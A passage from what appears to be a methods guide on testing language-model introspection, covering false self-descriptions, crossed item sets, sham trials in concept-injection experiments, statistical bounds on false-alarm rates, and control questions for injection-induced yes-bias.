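A memorised fact is less useful if the false description is true of the same system on another occasion. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* uses such descriptions by asking the same question on runs with an altered computation and on runs without one. The facts stored permanently in the model are the same in both runs, so correct answers to both must depend on something about the run. The model may be relying on something visible, such as strange wording in its earlier output, rather than on its internal state.

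A false description can also be one that was true of the model at an earlier stage of training. For example, "You prefer flats with more floor space" was true of the original model and is false of copy A. Models may well get such items wrong. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour and found that the training also changed the behaviour, so the models' reports partly described how they had behaved before. The experimenter should therefore measure the weights after all training has finished, including any training in how to report them. Items about an earlier stage lack the advantage of items about two runs, because training can change the stored facts as well as the habit.

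The hardest false descriptions reverse one detail of an accurate one. For example, "You prefer flats with lower rents, less floor space and less daylight" is right about copy A on two of three points. Carlson and colleagues tested a similar case by showing 100 students line-ups of computer-generated faces that were identical except for one, two or three features (eyes, nose or mouth). The students were least accurate when only one feature varied.

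They had predicted this from a simple model of memory. Suppose each feature of the face the witness saw adds an average of 1 to the feeling of familiarity, and each new feature adds 0. The right face has three familiar features, so it averages 3, and a face with one new feature averages 2. The discrimination score is the difference between these averages divided by the typical spread of the values. It is 0.48 with one new feature, 1.00 with two and 1.55 with three. By the same reasoning, an AI model that judges a description by its overall fit could easily accept one that is two-thirds right.

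People sometimes accept false descriptions even of their own opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey on moral questions and used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. When they went over the survey again, 69% missed at least one of the reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had originally said. *Self-delivered misinformation* reports a related experiment in which researchers secretly altered 161 answers and participants corrected 61% of them. Because the altered answers appeared to be their own, participants had a reason to accept them that a model reading an unattributed description does not have. Still, few would conclude that these people had no access to their opinions. A system that accepts descriptions with one detail reversed may likewise have coarse knowledge of itself, and an experimenter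 can check by reversing two details and then three.

If the system rejects a description with one wrong detail but accepts the version with the correct detail, that is strong evidence that it has information about that detail. Without that comparison, the system may be rejecting every long or specific description.

The order of difficulty is approximate. A documented fact about a sibling model can be harder for a model to reject than a reversed preference it has acted on thousands of times. The kinds are mainly useful for interpreting results. If a model rejects nine out of ten false items, the conclusion depends on whether those nine were about talking furniture or about daylight.

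### The same sentence for two copies

Even when an experimenter carefully matches two sentences, a model may respond to a difference between them that nobody noticed. A crossed design avoids this by giving the same sentence to two systems, only one of which it describes correctly. For example, copies A and B might both be given the sentence "You prefer flats with more floor space", which is true only of copy B. Its length, tone and plausibility are the same for both copies, but only copy B should accept it.

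In the flat-choosing example, the experimenter first trains the copies and measures their weights from new choices. The experimenter then writes sentences that, according to the measured weights, are true of one copy and false of the other. About half should be true of copy A and half of copy B, with positive and negative sentences in both groups. Each copy receives every sentence in a fresh conversation, with an identical prompt that contains no listings, past choices or names for the copies. The experimenter then compares the two copies' answers to each sentence.

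A judge who sees only the sentence cannot do better than chance, however the sentence is worded. If the judge says yes with probability p, the judge is right with probability p about the copy that the sentence describes and with probability 1 - p about the other copy. These add up to 1, so the average is one half for any value of p. This holds whether the judge goes by common sense, technical vocabulary, flattery or a habit of agreeing. To do better, a judge must say yes more often about the copy that the sentence describes than about the other copy.

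This table lists eight items for the hypothetical experiment. Some count as a given kind of false item only for the copy named, because they are true of the other copy.

| | Description | Kind of false item | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You ask the furniture which flat to choose. | Absurd | False | False |
| 2 | You walk through each flat before you choose. | Impossible for this kind of system | False | False |
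| 3 | You compare the fendric ratings in the listings. | Invented term | False | False |
| 4 | You prefer flats with more floor space. | For copy A: true of itself before training | False | True |
| 5 | You prefer flats with lower rents. | For copy B: true of itself before training | True | False |
| 6 | You do not prefer flats with more daylight. | For copy A: true of another system | False | True |
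| 7 | You do not give size more weight than rent. | For copy B: true of another system | True | False |
| 8 | You prefer flats with lower rents, less floor space and less daylight. | For copy A: one detail reversed | False | False |

Only items 4 to 7 are crossed, and the experimenter should score them separately. A copy that answers no to every item gets six of the eight right but only two of the four crossed ones. A copy would also get two of those four by answering yes to every item, by accepting the positive sentences and rejecting the negative ones, or by still describing the original model, which prefers cheap, large, bright flats and gives size more weight than rent. Four items are too few for a real experiment, because a copy that guesses has a one in sixteen chance of getting them all right. With more attributes or more kinds of choice, the experimenter can write dozens of crossed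 items on the same pattern.

In the full set, items 1 to 3 need to be paired with easy true items, such as "You compare the rents in the listings". Otherwise, a copy might learn to expect simple sentences to be false.

Item 8 is false of both copies, so its wording might reveal that it is false. To cross it, the experimenter needs a third copy that likes cheap, small, dark flats and differs from copy A only in its preference for light. The experimenter can then give copy A and the third copy both sentences: item 8 and the version that ends in "more daylight". Each sentence is true of one copy and wrong in only one detail about the other, which combines the hardest kind of false item with complete control over the wording.

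Blandfort and Pawar made a similar comparison without training special copies. They had models predict their own behaviour on test questions that the models could see, then scored each model's predictions against the measured behaviour of every model in the study. The predictions correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and at 0.25 with that of the others. The small difference suggests that nearly all of the models' modest apparent self-knowledge is knowledge of how AI assistants behave in general.

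The average of the other models' self-predictions was more accurate about a given model (0.35) than that model's own predictions (0.24). This comparison is less fair because averaging predictions removes some of their noise. The near-tie between 0.27 and 0.25 is more informative because it compares single models with single models.

Off-the-shelf models make a weaker crossed set than copies of one model trained to have different preferences. Off-the-shelf models share many habits, so fewer sentences are true of one and false of another, and they differ in general ability and in how readily they agree with a statement. The copies start out identical in all these respects, so a difference between their answers must come from the training. That training may also have taught them to state their preferences, and no choice of wording can rule this out.

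## Running trials on which nothing was altered

An experimenter who can inject concepts into a model can use sham trials, in which nothing is injected, instead of writing false descriptions. The experimenter asks "Do you detect an injected thought?" on every trial, and the correct answer on a sham trial is no. Because the wording is always the same, there is no need to match false items to true ones in tone or plausibility. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* traces sham trials to the catch trials of psychophysics, in which researchers ask people about a stimulus without presenting one.

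### Lindsey's experiment

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Lindsey. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread." and recorded the activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for the same request with 100 other words, such as "desks", "laughter" and "oxygen". The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common and leaves mostly what is specific to bread. The main experiment used vectors for 50 words.

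At the start of each test conversation, the user claimed to be an interpretability researcher who could inject "thoughts" into the model's "mind" and would do so on 50% of trials, using the other 50% as controls. After a scripted "Ok" from the model, the user announced "Trial 1" and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector at a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8, from just before the words "Trial 1" until the end of the model's answer.

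Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, claim to detect an injected thought, and name the right concept or a closely related one. The claim also had to come before any mention of the concept, because a model that has already written about bread, for example, could infer the injection from its own words. This rule excluded an answer in which the model denied any injection, mentioned its "typical amphitheaters", and only then reported that something was odd.

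Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at its best setting, an injection strength of 2 at a layer two thirds of the way through the network. It usually missed weaker injections, and under strong ones it often produced nonsense or wrote as if the concept were physically present. It succeeded most often with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Lindsey also tested whether the model was claiming detection only to bring up a concept that the injection pushed it to mention. He changed the prompt to say that the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The success rate was 18% in 50 trials, so the model didn't seem to be claiming detection only for that reason.

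The 20% may be slightly too high. Lindsey ran 50 trials at each combination of layer and strength and reported the rate from the best combination. The highest of many noisy rates tends to overstate the true rate. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, avoided this when they injected concepts into models that read images as well as text. They chose the setting for Google's Gemma-3-27B on 50 concepts and then tested it on 100 others. The success rate was 38% on the first set and 33% on the second.

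When Lindsey injected nothing, the production models (the versions that Anthropic releases) gave no false alarms in 100 trials. But some of Anthropic's unreleased "helpful-only" variants often reported injections that had not happened. These variants start from the same pretrained models but go through different post-training, intended to stop them refusing requests. In its false alarms, the helpful-only Claude Opus 4 most often named "apple" and "elephant". Base models, which have had no post-training, also had fairly high false-alarm rates.

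Lindsey scored each model by subtracting its false-alarm rate from its success rate, and no base model scored above zero. This comparison is harsh because a success requires the right word, while a false alarm can involve any word. A base model could say yes more often under injection and still score below zero because it named the wrong concepts. But *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up on open models, compares how often models say yes on each type of trial and finds that base Gemma3-27B does so about as often on sham trials (42.3%) as on injection trials. Subtracting the rates also hides how often a model is wrong. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary for general readers, charts only the difference, so 20% successes with no false alarms would look the same as 60% successes with 40% false alarms.

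### How much a clean record proves

A model with a substantial false-alarm rate can still complete a short run of shams without an error. Suppose it wrongly answers yes on a fraction f of shams, and the trials are independent. The chance of no false alarms in n shams is then (1 - f)ⁿ. If f is 5%, a run of 30 shams has a 21% chance of producing no false alarms.

The usual upper bound is the value of f at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. To find it, set (1 - f)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for f:

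f = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)

The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore 9.5% after 30 clean shams, 5.8% after 50 and 3.0% after 100. For quick estimates, 3/n is close enough. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless.

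An experimenter can also choose the bound first and calculate how many shams it requires. Solving the same equation for n gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - f), rounded up. The last column of this table shows how many shams are needed for the same bound if one of them produces a false alarm.

| To show that the false-alarm rate is below | Shams needed with no false alarms | Shams needed with one false alarm |
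|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 3% | 99 | 157 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Planning for the last column is safer, because a single false alarm in 59 shams raises the bound from 5% to 7.8%. The experimenter should fix the number of shams in advance, since adding more until the bound is low enough makes the stated 95% confidence too high.

The upper bound on the false-alarm rate only needs to be well below the hit rate. Lindsey's 100 sham trials without a false alarm are enough for Opus 4.1, because a false-alarm rate of 3% could not produce successes on 20% of trials, and a false alarm would also have to name the right word to count as a success. If a model succeeded on only 8% of injection trials, 30 sham trials without a false alarm would not rule out a false-alarm rate of 8%.

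When there are no false alarms, two common methods give a confidence interval from 0% to 0%, however few the shams. One is the textbook formula based on the normal distribution, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using for small sets of model trials. The other is the bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the observed data, so every sample from 100 noes is another 100 noes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) checked how often different intervals contain the true rate for yes-or-no data. Basic bootstrap intervals contained it only 69% of the time with 15 trials and 91% with 100. Wilson intervals, an older method that a spreadsheet can compute, stayed close to 95% throughout. For 0 false alarms in 100 shams, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%, slightly wider than the one-sided bound because it allows for error in both directions.

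All these calculations assume independent trials. At a sampling temperature of 0, a model gives essentially the same answer every time, so 100 repeats of one prompt amount to one trial. Lindsey used a temperature of 1, which makes the repeats informative, but only about that prompt.

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change the false alarm rate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports no false alarms on trials numbered 1 to 10, but when the researchers wrote "Trial 30" instead, the model reliably reported an injected thought about apples. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues recorded only 3 false alarms in 972 sham trials with Gemma-3-27B, which gives an upper bound of about 0.8% on the false alarm rate. Under a paraphrase of the prompt, with nothing injected, the same model reported an injected thought on 93% of pictures of objects and named associations with the picture, such as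 "temptation" for an apple.

False alarms also depend on the material that accompanies the question. Another model in that study, InternVL3.5-8B, gave 150 false alarms in 151 shams, all on pictures of objects and none on a plain grey image. If the shams had used only the grey image, the model would have seemed to give no false alarms. *Latent Introspection* (2026) varied what a model read before the question. With no injection, the average probability of a yes was 47% after a poetic document and 0.8% after one explaining how a model might be able to detect an injection.

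An experimenter should therefore spread the shams over several wordings and contexts, and compare each group with injection trials that used the same wording and context. Even then, the combined total is less informative than it looks. If 300 shams cover ten wordings, and each wording always gets the same answer, the experimenter has only ten independent observations. If all ten answers are no, the upper bound on the false-positive rate is 26%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent noes would give.

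### Setting up the trials

Each trial should have its own conversation, as with written items, so that earlier answers do not influence later ones. A sham trial that follows an injection in the same conversation may also carry traces of that injection, because language models store the results of processing earlier text and reuse them when writing later text. These traces can remain after the experimenter stops adding the vector. *Latent Introspection* tested for them and found that a model given the explanatory document identified an earlier injection in 39.9% of cases.

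If each trial is a separate conversation, the model cannot learn what share of the trials are shams, so the experimenter can run as many shams as the bound requires without changing how the model answers. Lindsey told the models that half the trials were controls. There were actually 100 control trials and far more injection trials (50 for every combination of layer and strength), but no model could have discovered this. An experimenter who wants the statement to be true can toss a coin to decide whether each trial is a sham, and keep running trials until there are enough shams.

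Researchers differ in what they tell the model about the share of trials that are altered. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a study of injected pain states, uses a prompt that says "on many trials nothing is altered" but gives no figure. One prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* says that only 20% of trials contain an injection, when the real share is 50%, and tells the model to be conservative. Neither this prompt nor the standard one produced false alarms in the two models tested. Because the standard prompt left no false alarms to reduce, the comparison can't show whether the stated share matters. Paulhus and colleagues found that people over-claim less when warned about invented items, so a warning may also make a model miss real injections. Whichever statement the experimenter chooses, it must be the same in sham and injection trials.

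The model needs to know what kind of event the question is about. Lindsey also tried asking Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without mentioning injections. It said yes on 20% of trials with nothing injected and 42% with an injection, but its answers suggested awareness of the injected concept in only 2 of the 50 injection trials. It is unclear whether the yes answers with nothing injected were wrong, since a model might reasonably call the question itself unusual. "Do you detect an injected thought?", by contrast, has a definite answer that the experimenter knows.

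Running shams and injections in random order spreads any change in the model or the software over both kinds of trial. If all the shams ran on Monday and all the injections on Friday, an update in between could look like detection. Random order matters less for a model that starts each trial afresh than for a person who can guess what comes next. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* also pairs each injection run with a sham on the same item. Sending the shams through the same code, with the injection strength set to zero, removes another difference between the two kinds of trial.

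The grader should not know which trials are shams. Lindsey's instructions for judging whether an answer claimed detection did not reveal this, although an answer's content might. But the instructions for judging whether the model had named the concept included the injected word. A grader who knows that the word is "oceans" may accept a vague remark about depth, whereas a sham has no injected word to match. One remedy is to assign each sham a random word from the same list and have the grader judge all the answers together. If the grader finds matches on the shams, the standard is too loose.

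Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used a similar check on their injection trials. They scored Gemma-3-27B's answers against unrelated concepts, and none matched. They also had a person judge 307 pairs of concepts and answers blind. Two language-model judges scored 0.93 and 0.95 for agreement with that person, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A program that compared word meanings was more lenient and scored 0.65. Because only one person graded the pairs, they did not measure that person's errors.

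### What sham trials cannot detect

Even a perfect set of shams cannot show whether an injection biases a model's answers, because nothing is injected on them. An injection might make the model more likely to say yes to any question, or weaken its usual tendency to say no. The model would then say yes more often on injection trials and never on shams, which is the same pattern that real detection would produce.

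Requiring the model to name the concept does not solve this. A vector for "bread" tends to make a model talk about bread, whether or not it has detected anything. If the disturbance makes the model say yes and the vector then makes it say "bread", the answer can meet all of Lindsey's criteria, including that the claim of detection comes before the name of the concept.

In Lindsey's trials with random vectors, which stand for no known concept, the model reported no injections until the vectors were as large as a concept vector at strength 8. It then reported one on 9 of 100 trials. On those nine trials, the model may have noticed a disturbance, or the vector may have pushed it towards answering yes. Running 10,000 trials with nothing altered would not help to decide between these explanations. The experimenter has to leave the vector in place and ask a different question whose correct answer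 is no.

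## Asking false questions while the system is disturbed

An experimenter might ask "Is the Earth flat?" while the vector for "bread" is in place. Several groups have asked open models false questions like this one, and most found that injection can make a yes more likely. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the question.

### How a disturbance turns a no into a yes

A model that reliably answers no to a question gives "no" a far higher probability than "yes". Researchers measure this gap as a logit difference, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". The logit difference is zero when both answers are equally likely and negative when "no" is more likely. If the logit difference is g and the model answers either yes or no, the probability of a yes is 1 / (1 + e^(-g)).

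*Introspection or confusion?* (Godet, 2025), a forum study of small open models, argues that the gap is about zero on average, so almost any disturbance will tend to bring a very negative gap closer to zero. This can happen without the model noticing anything, because it only has to become less confident in answering no.

Disturbances that affect every question in the same way can still have very unequal effects on the answers, as these invented numbers show:

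| Question | Nothing injected | Injection adds 3 to every gap | Injection halves every gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you detect an injected thought?" | Gap -3, 5% yes | Gap 0, 50% yes | Gap -1.5, 18% yes |
| "Is the Earth flat?" | Gap -10, under 0.01% yes | Gap -7, 0.1% yes | Gap -5, 0.7% yes |

The model detects nothing in either case, but an experimenter who counted yeses would think that the injection affected only the first question. Comparing how much each gap changed corrects this mistake if the injection adds 3 to both gaps, but not if it halves them, because the gap for the Earth question then rises by 5 and the other by only 1.5. Both comparisons are reliable only if the two questions start with about the same gap.

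### False questions about the world

Godet injected a vector for "all caps" into Mistral Small, a model with 22 billion parameters, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, separately, whether it believed that 1+1=3. As the injection grew stronger, the gap between "yes" and "no" closed in much the same way on both questions, and the pattern across layers was also the same. At a strength of about 6, the model said yes to the injected thought and no to 1+1=3. An experimenter who tested only that strength and recorded only whether the model said yes or no would have reported a successful control.

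Lindsey had run a control like this on Opus 4.1, using unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and found no increase in yeses. Godet objects that a count of yeses can miss a large change in the gap. Lindsey's control could therefore have missed the bias in Opus 4.1, though the objection doesn't show that the model has it. Other models may differ. A commenter repeated Godet's test on Google's Gemma 2 models and found that the vector for "sandwich" affected the question about injection more than the false one, while the vector for "water" affected both similarly.

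Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured the effect more systematically in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They showed the model a sentence such as "The door opens slowly", injected a vector over that sentence alone, and asked whether the model had detected an injected thought there. They tested 40 combinations of layer and strength, with 10 vectors and 10 sentences for each. Without an injection, the gap was -3.96, which corresponds to about a 2% chance of a yes. The strongest injection at the first layer raised the gap by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on false questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?"

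Across the 40 combinations, the changes on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999, and the average difference between them was only -0.01. The correlation alone would not rule out detection, because the gap on the injection question could have risen by a fixed extra amount every time, but the average difference shows no such extra rise.

Before applying this control, Hahami and colleagues calculated a detection accuracy of 97.3% for the strongest injection at the first layer. This figure comes from measuring each answer against the model's usual gap, not from counting how often the model said "yes". The average gap was still -0.77, which favours "no". From layer 8 onwards, injection on average moved the answers to both questions slightly towards "no", so a disturbance doesn't always favour "yes".

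*Introspection or entropy?* (Sridharan, 2026) extended the comparison to 14 open models from five families. Each model's score was the change in its gap on the injection question minus the change on false factual questions. The average score was 0.013, but scores ranged from -2.83 for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to 4.14 for one with 1.7 billion. Sridharan's confidence interval for the average, -0.14 to 0.16, is too narrow to generalise to other models. Because the scores vary so much, an interval that treated the 14 models as the sample would extend about 1 in each direction.

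The size of the change depended largely on the starting gap, with more negative gaps moving further towards yes. To test whether injection favours yes or weakens whatever answer the model would have given, Sridharan reversed the questions, asking "Is the Earth round?" and "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" A bias towards yes would strengthen the yes about the Earth, while a general weakening would push it towards no. On average, both answers moved towards no in Qwen-235B and towards yes in Gemma-1B. But when Sridharan plotted the questions by their starting gaps, large gaps in either direction had shrunk towards zero.

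This favours the weakening explanation. It also means reversing a question is not a sufficient control. If a model normally says yes to "Was this a control trial?", weakening its answer and detecting the injection would both push it towards no.

*Latent Introspection* used control questions with different baseline probabilities of a yes, and stopped the injection before asking any questions. On questions with obvious answers, the probability of a yes moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is weak reassurance, because a probability near 0% or 100% hardly moves even when the gap between the yes and no logits changes a lot. Four "confusing" questions are more informative. One was "Do snakes have eyelids?", where the correct answer is no but many people believe otherwise, and the model's usual answer was unreliable. Injection raised the probability of a yes on these four questions by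 up to 25.8 points, compared with up to 39.1 for the question about injection.

At least 13 points therefore remain under the best prompt, but under several other prompts the answers to the confusing questions shifted more than the answers to the real one. Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors had almost no effect, which is some evidence against the idea that any disturbance produces yes answers.

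### Tasks with no yes or no

Hahami and colleagues also used two tasks in which a bias towards answering yes would not improve accuracy. In one, they listed ten sentences, injected a vector over one of them, and had the model give the number of the altered sentence. The model was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. In the other, they injected the same vector over two sentences at different strengths, and the model picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, against 50% by chance. Both results depended on injecting at an early layer, and accuracy fell to chance when the injection was at later layers. The researchers describe this as partial introspection.

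*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), a follow-up on six models, recommends these tasks in place of yes-or-no questions for small models. Every model except the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, did better than chance at its best setting. But a model's best result can be far above its average. In the ten-sentence task, the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 100% at its best setting but averaged 16.8% over all settings. Its average in the strength task was 44.1%, which is below chance.

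These tasks need control questions too, because the altered sentence may stand out whatever the model is asked. A reader of the forum post that introduced the sentence task tried other questions on Qwen 2.5 14B, with five sentences instead of ten. The model picked the altered sentence 90.0% of the time when asked "Which is most abstract?", compared with 89.2% when asked about injected thoughts. It picked that sentence 80.4% of the time when asked "Which stands out?" and only 1.0% of the time when asked "Which is most concrete?"

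The vectors in that post ran from specific words to general ones, such as from "dog" to "animal", so they may have added something like abstractness to the sentence. A model could then find the sentence by its altered meaning, without detecting that its activations had been changed. Hahami and colleagues built their vectors differently, so the result may not apply to them, but an experimenter can easily run the same check.

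### Asking about the wrong concept

Sridharan also ran a mismatch test, in which the false question is about the injection itself. The prompt says that the researcher may have injected a thought about "oceans" and asks whether the model detected one. The vector stands for "oceans" on some trials and for a very different concept, such as "masquerades", on others, where the correct answer is no. Both kinds of trial use the same wording and so have the same starting gap, which avoids the main weakness of questions about the Earth.

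Sridharan ran the test with 50 concepts, pairing each with the five whose vectors were least similar to its own. The matching vector did not move the answer towards yes significantly more than the mismatched one in any of the 14 models, so a yes to the question about oceans was not evidence that these models had detected oceans. They may still have detected a disturbance without identifying it, which could produce a yes in both cases. The test also pooled seven layers and five strengths, which could hide a difference that exists at only a few settings.

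Models sometimes name the right concept, which is puzzling if they can't tell which one is present. Sridharan attributes this to leakage from the vector, which is still active while the model answers. In a reply to the post, a co-author of *Latent Introspection* pointed out that this leakage can't occur in their experiments, where the injection stops before the question. At a layer just before the output, their model still identified "programming" from a list of nine concepts 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, though it never identified "cats" or "bread". However, the model's stored results from the altered text might still make some words more likely without the model recognising that a concept had been injected.

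### Hands, cows and other models

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the widest range of false questions. They repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B, using 821 concepts (Lindsey's 50 words and 771 other common nouns). At the best settings, Qwen reported an injected thought on 53.9% of trials and Llama on 31.7%. Neither model gave false alarms on sham trials.

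Lederman and Mahowald first checked for a general bias towards yes with 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. They asked each question 750 times per model, injecting the ten concepts that the model had detected most often, at 15 layers and five strengths. Qwen's rate of yes answers was at most 2.9% on 17 of the questions, and Llama's was at most 0.7% on 18. They conclude that injection does not produce a general bias towards yes.

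Some of the exceptions look like the weakening that Sridharan describes. Even without injection, Qwen wrongly said yes to two of the questions: whether it could remember previous conversations and whether a household fire can destroy a diamond. Under injection, its rate of yes answers fell to 54.0% and 51.5%, respectively. The researchers had asked each question only once without injection, so Qwen may not have said yes every time if they had repeated it.

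Another exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" Qwen said no without injection and yes on 22.7% of trials with it. This may be connected to "apple", the models' most common wrong guess about what the researchers had injected. At some early layers and moderate strengths, "apple" made up more than 85% of Qwen's wrong guesses. The guess may be a default, since Qwen also gives "apple" a 96.9% probability when asked to name a word. "Apple" made up 21.3% of Llama's wrong guesses too, although Llama almost never says it when asked to name a word, and the researchers can't fully explain this.

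Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answers, while correct ones often came later, after about 15 to 43 words depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the answer began, Qwen reported injections almost as often but named the right concept much less often, at least for injections at middle and late layers. Sridharan's leakage explanation therefore seems right about much of the naming, but the vector did not have to be active during the answer for Qwen to report an injection. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect an anomaly without identifying its content and then supply a plausible word, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants supplied plausible causes.

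They also wrote false questions that copied the form of the experiment. In one, the researcher claimed to be able to give the model hands that it could feel, and said that this would happen on 50% of trials. In another, Donald Trump would inject a thought into a cow's mind on 50% of trials. Qwen always said no to the cow question with nothing injected. With an injection, its answers were very different from those to the plain questions:

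| Question to Qwen under injection | Form of the prompt | Yeses |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you have a physical form?" | Plain question | 0.4% |
| "Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind?" | Copies the experiment | 16.3% |
| "Do you have hands you can feel right now?" | Copies the experiment | 29% |
| "Do you detect an injected thought?" | The experiment itself | About 30% to 60% |

The test with the plain question covered more layers and fewer concepts, so its figure is not strictly comparable. But the difference between 0.4% and 29% is large enough to suggest that plain questions greatly understate the bias in an injection experiment.

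Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some detection remains after these controls, because Qwen said yes more readily to the real question than to the false ones. They suggest that the model is more willing to affirm something an experimenter can do. But this willingness could also explain the result without any detection. Before the disturbance, the model may favor no less strongly for a plausible claim than for an absurd one, so a disturbance could turn more of those noes into yeses.

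A question about another model avoids much of this difference in plausibility. The researchers showed each model a transcript of the experiment with an invented AI model and asked whether somebody had injected a thought into that model. The transcript ended before the invented model answered, so it contained no evidence either way. When the researchers injected concepts into the model reading the transcript, it often said yes. For many injection layers, it said yes about the invented model about as often as it reported an injection into itself, and sometimes more often, so its reports about itself for those layers are weak evidence of introspection. Qwen reported injections into itself clearly more often than into the invented model only when the researchers injected concepts at layers 20 to 35, at the higher strengths.

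In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the difference at those layers as evidence that the model has direct access to its own state. They later noticed that the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they wrote long prompts that showed the model a transcript of a conversation with "yourself", the model reported few injections at the early layers, just as it had for the other model. Prompt length seemed to account for the difference.

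They then tried a short prompt that asked Qwen whether it detected a thought in another model called "Chat". Qwen said yes far more often than with the long prompt about another model, but in many cases still significantly less often than when asked about itself. This is some evidence of direct access, but the researchers are now less confident in that conclusion because the results depend so much on the prompt.

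Requiring the model to name the concept would exclude many yeses caused by bias, but it may also exclude real detection. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a forum post, found no successes in 400 trials when an answer had to meet all of Lindsey's criteria. At low strengths, the model's answers were coherent but did not mention the concept, and at high strengths they mentioned it in the middle of nonsense. The author tested only two concepts, on a compressed version of the model. The result is compatible with the 31.7% that Lederman and Mahowald found for Llama, since they did not require the model to name anything for that figure.

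*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives a different reason to think that detection is more than a push towards yes. If a vector produced reports of injection only because it promoted yes, the opposite vector would promote no. The researchers subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected the difference into Gemma3-27B in both directions. For concepts that the model detected fairly often, both directions produced detection in 23.3% of pairs, compared with 3.2% for concepts that it detected less often. This result does not rule out a general weakening of the model's usual no, because a vector and its opposite could both cause that.

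### Subtracting the yeses to false questions

An experimenter can correct for these effects by subtracting the yes-rate on matched false questions from the yes-rate on the real question, with the same injection in both cases. "The same injection" means the same vector, layer and strength, over the same part of the conversation. If the model sometimes says yes with nothing injected, the experimenter should first subtract the sham rate for each question:

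corrected detection = (real question, injected - real question, sham) - (false questions, injected - false questions, sham)

A false question is well matched if it has the same framing, length and answer format as the real one, and a similar starting gap. If the experimenter can see answer probabilities, they can write a few dozen candidates, measure each one's gap with nothing injected, and keep those whose gaps are closest to the real question's. If they can't, questions the model occasionally gets wrong are better than ones like "Is the Earth flat?", which it may always answer correctly even when the gap has changed a lot.

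The choice of false question can decide the result. If Qwen says yes to the real question 30% to 60% of the time, subtracting its yes rate on the hands question leaves 1 to 31 percentage points, while subtracting its yes rate on the cow question leaves 14 to 44. Experimenters should therefore use several false questions, chosen before seeing the results, and report the yes rate for each.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* applies the same idea to injected emotions. While the same injection continued, the model either reported on its own state or judged the emotional tone of a neutral passage that it was told someone else had written. Under a strong pain injection, Llama-3.1-8B named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself and 38.3% of its judgements of the passage, so the self-reports alone don't show that it recognised its own state.

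Some differences remained. Under a strong fear injection, Qwen2.5-7B named fear in 37.2% of its reports about itself and in 7.5% of its judgements of the passage. The study tested sadness and fear in 20 combinations of model, emotion and strength. The models named the injected emotion more often in self-reports than in judgements of the passage in six of these combinations, and less often in two. According to the study, comparisons at high strength are hard to interpret because the models often stopped answering the question and wrote in the voice of the emotion. At the lower strength, where they still answered, they named pain in at most 1.9% of reports about themselves.

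Subtraction can also remove some real detections. In the hands experiment, the researcher tells the model that it may have been given a new sensation. A model that noticed something odd might attribute it to the only cause the prompt mentions and say that it had hands. Some of the 29% would then be real detections that the model misdescribed. The corrected figure may therefore be too low if the claim is only that the model noticed a disturbance, but the subtraction is fair if the claim is that it recognised an injected thought, because a model that would describe the same disturbance as a pair of hands has not recognised what it is.

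## Removing cues and rival causes that give the answer away

A system can reject every false item without knowing anything about itself if the text in front of it gives the answer away. Sometimes the item itself is enough, as with the claim about asking the furniture which flat to choose. The prompt can help too, as when Hedberg warned the models about bogus items. A model can also use its own earlier output. If it has just written three bizarre sentences, it can guess that its sampling temperature is high, and so can anyone else who reads them. Lindsey does not count such guesses as introspection, because his definition requires the reported state to influence the report internally, not through text the model has already produced.

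A crossed item set makes the wording useless as a cue, but it needs two systems and doesn't remove cues in the prompt or the output. An experimenter can check for every kind of visible cue by giving the same material to outside observers, who have no access to the system's state.

### Mock witnesses and outside observers

Researchers check whether a police line-up gives the suspect away by recruiting mock witnesses, people who never saw the crime. They read them the real witness's description of the culprit and ask them to pick the culprit out. In a fair line-up of six, about one mock witness in six should pick the suspect. Suppose that 30 out of 60 do, perhaps because the description mentions a beard and only the suspect has one. Dividing 60 by 30 gives the line-up a functional size of two, which means it protects an innocent suspect no better than a fair line-up of two people would.

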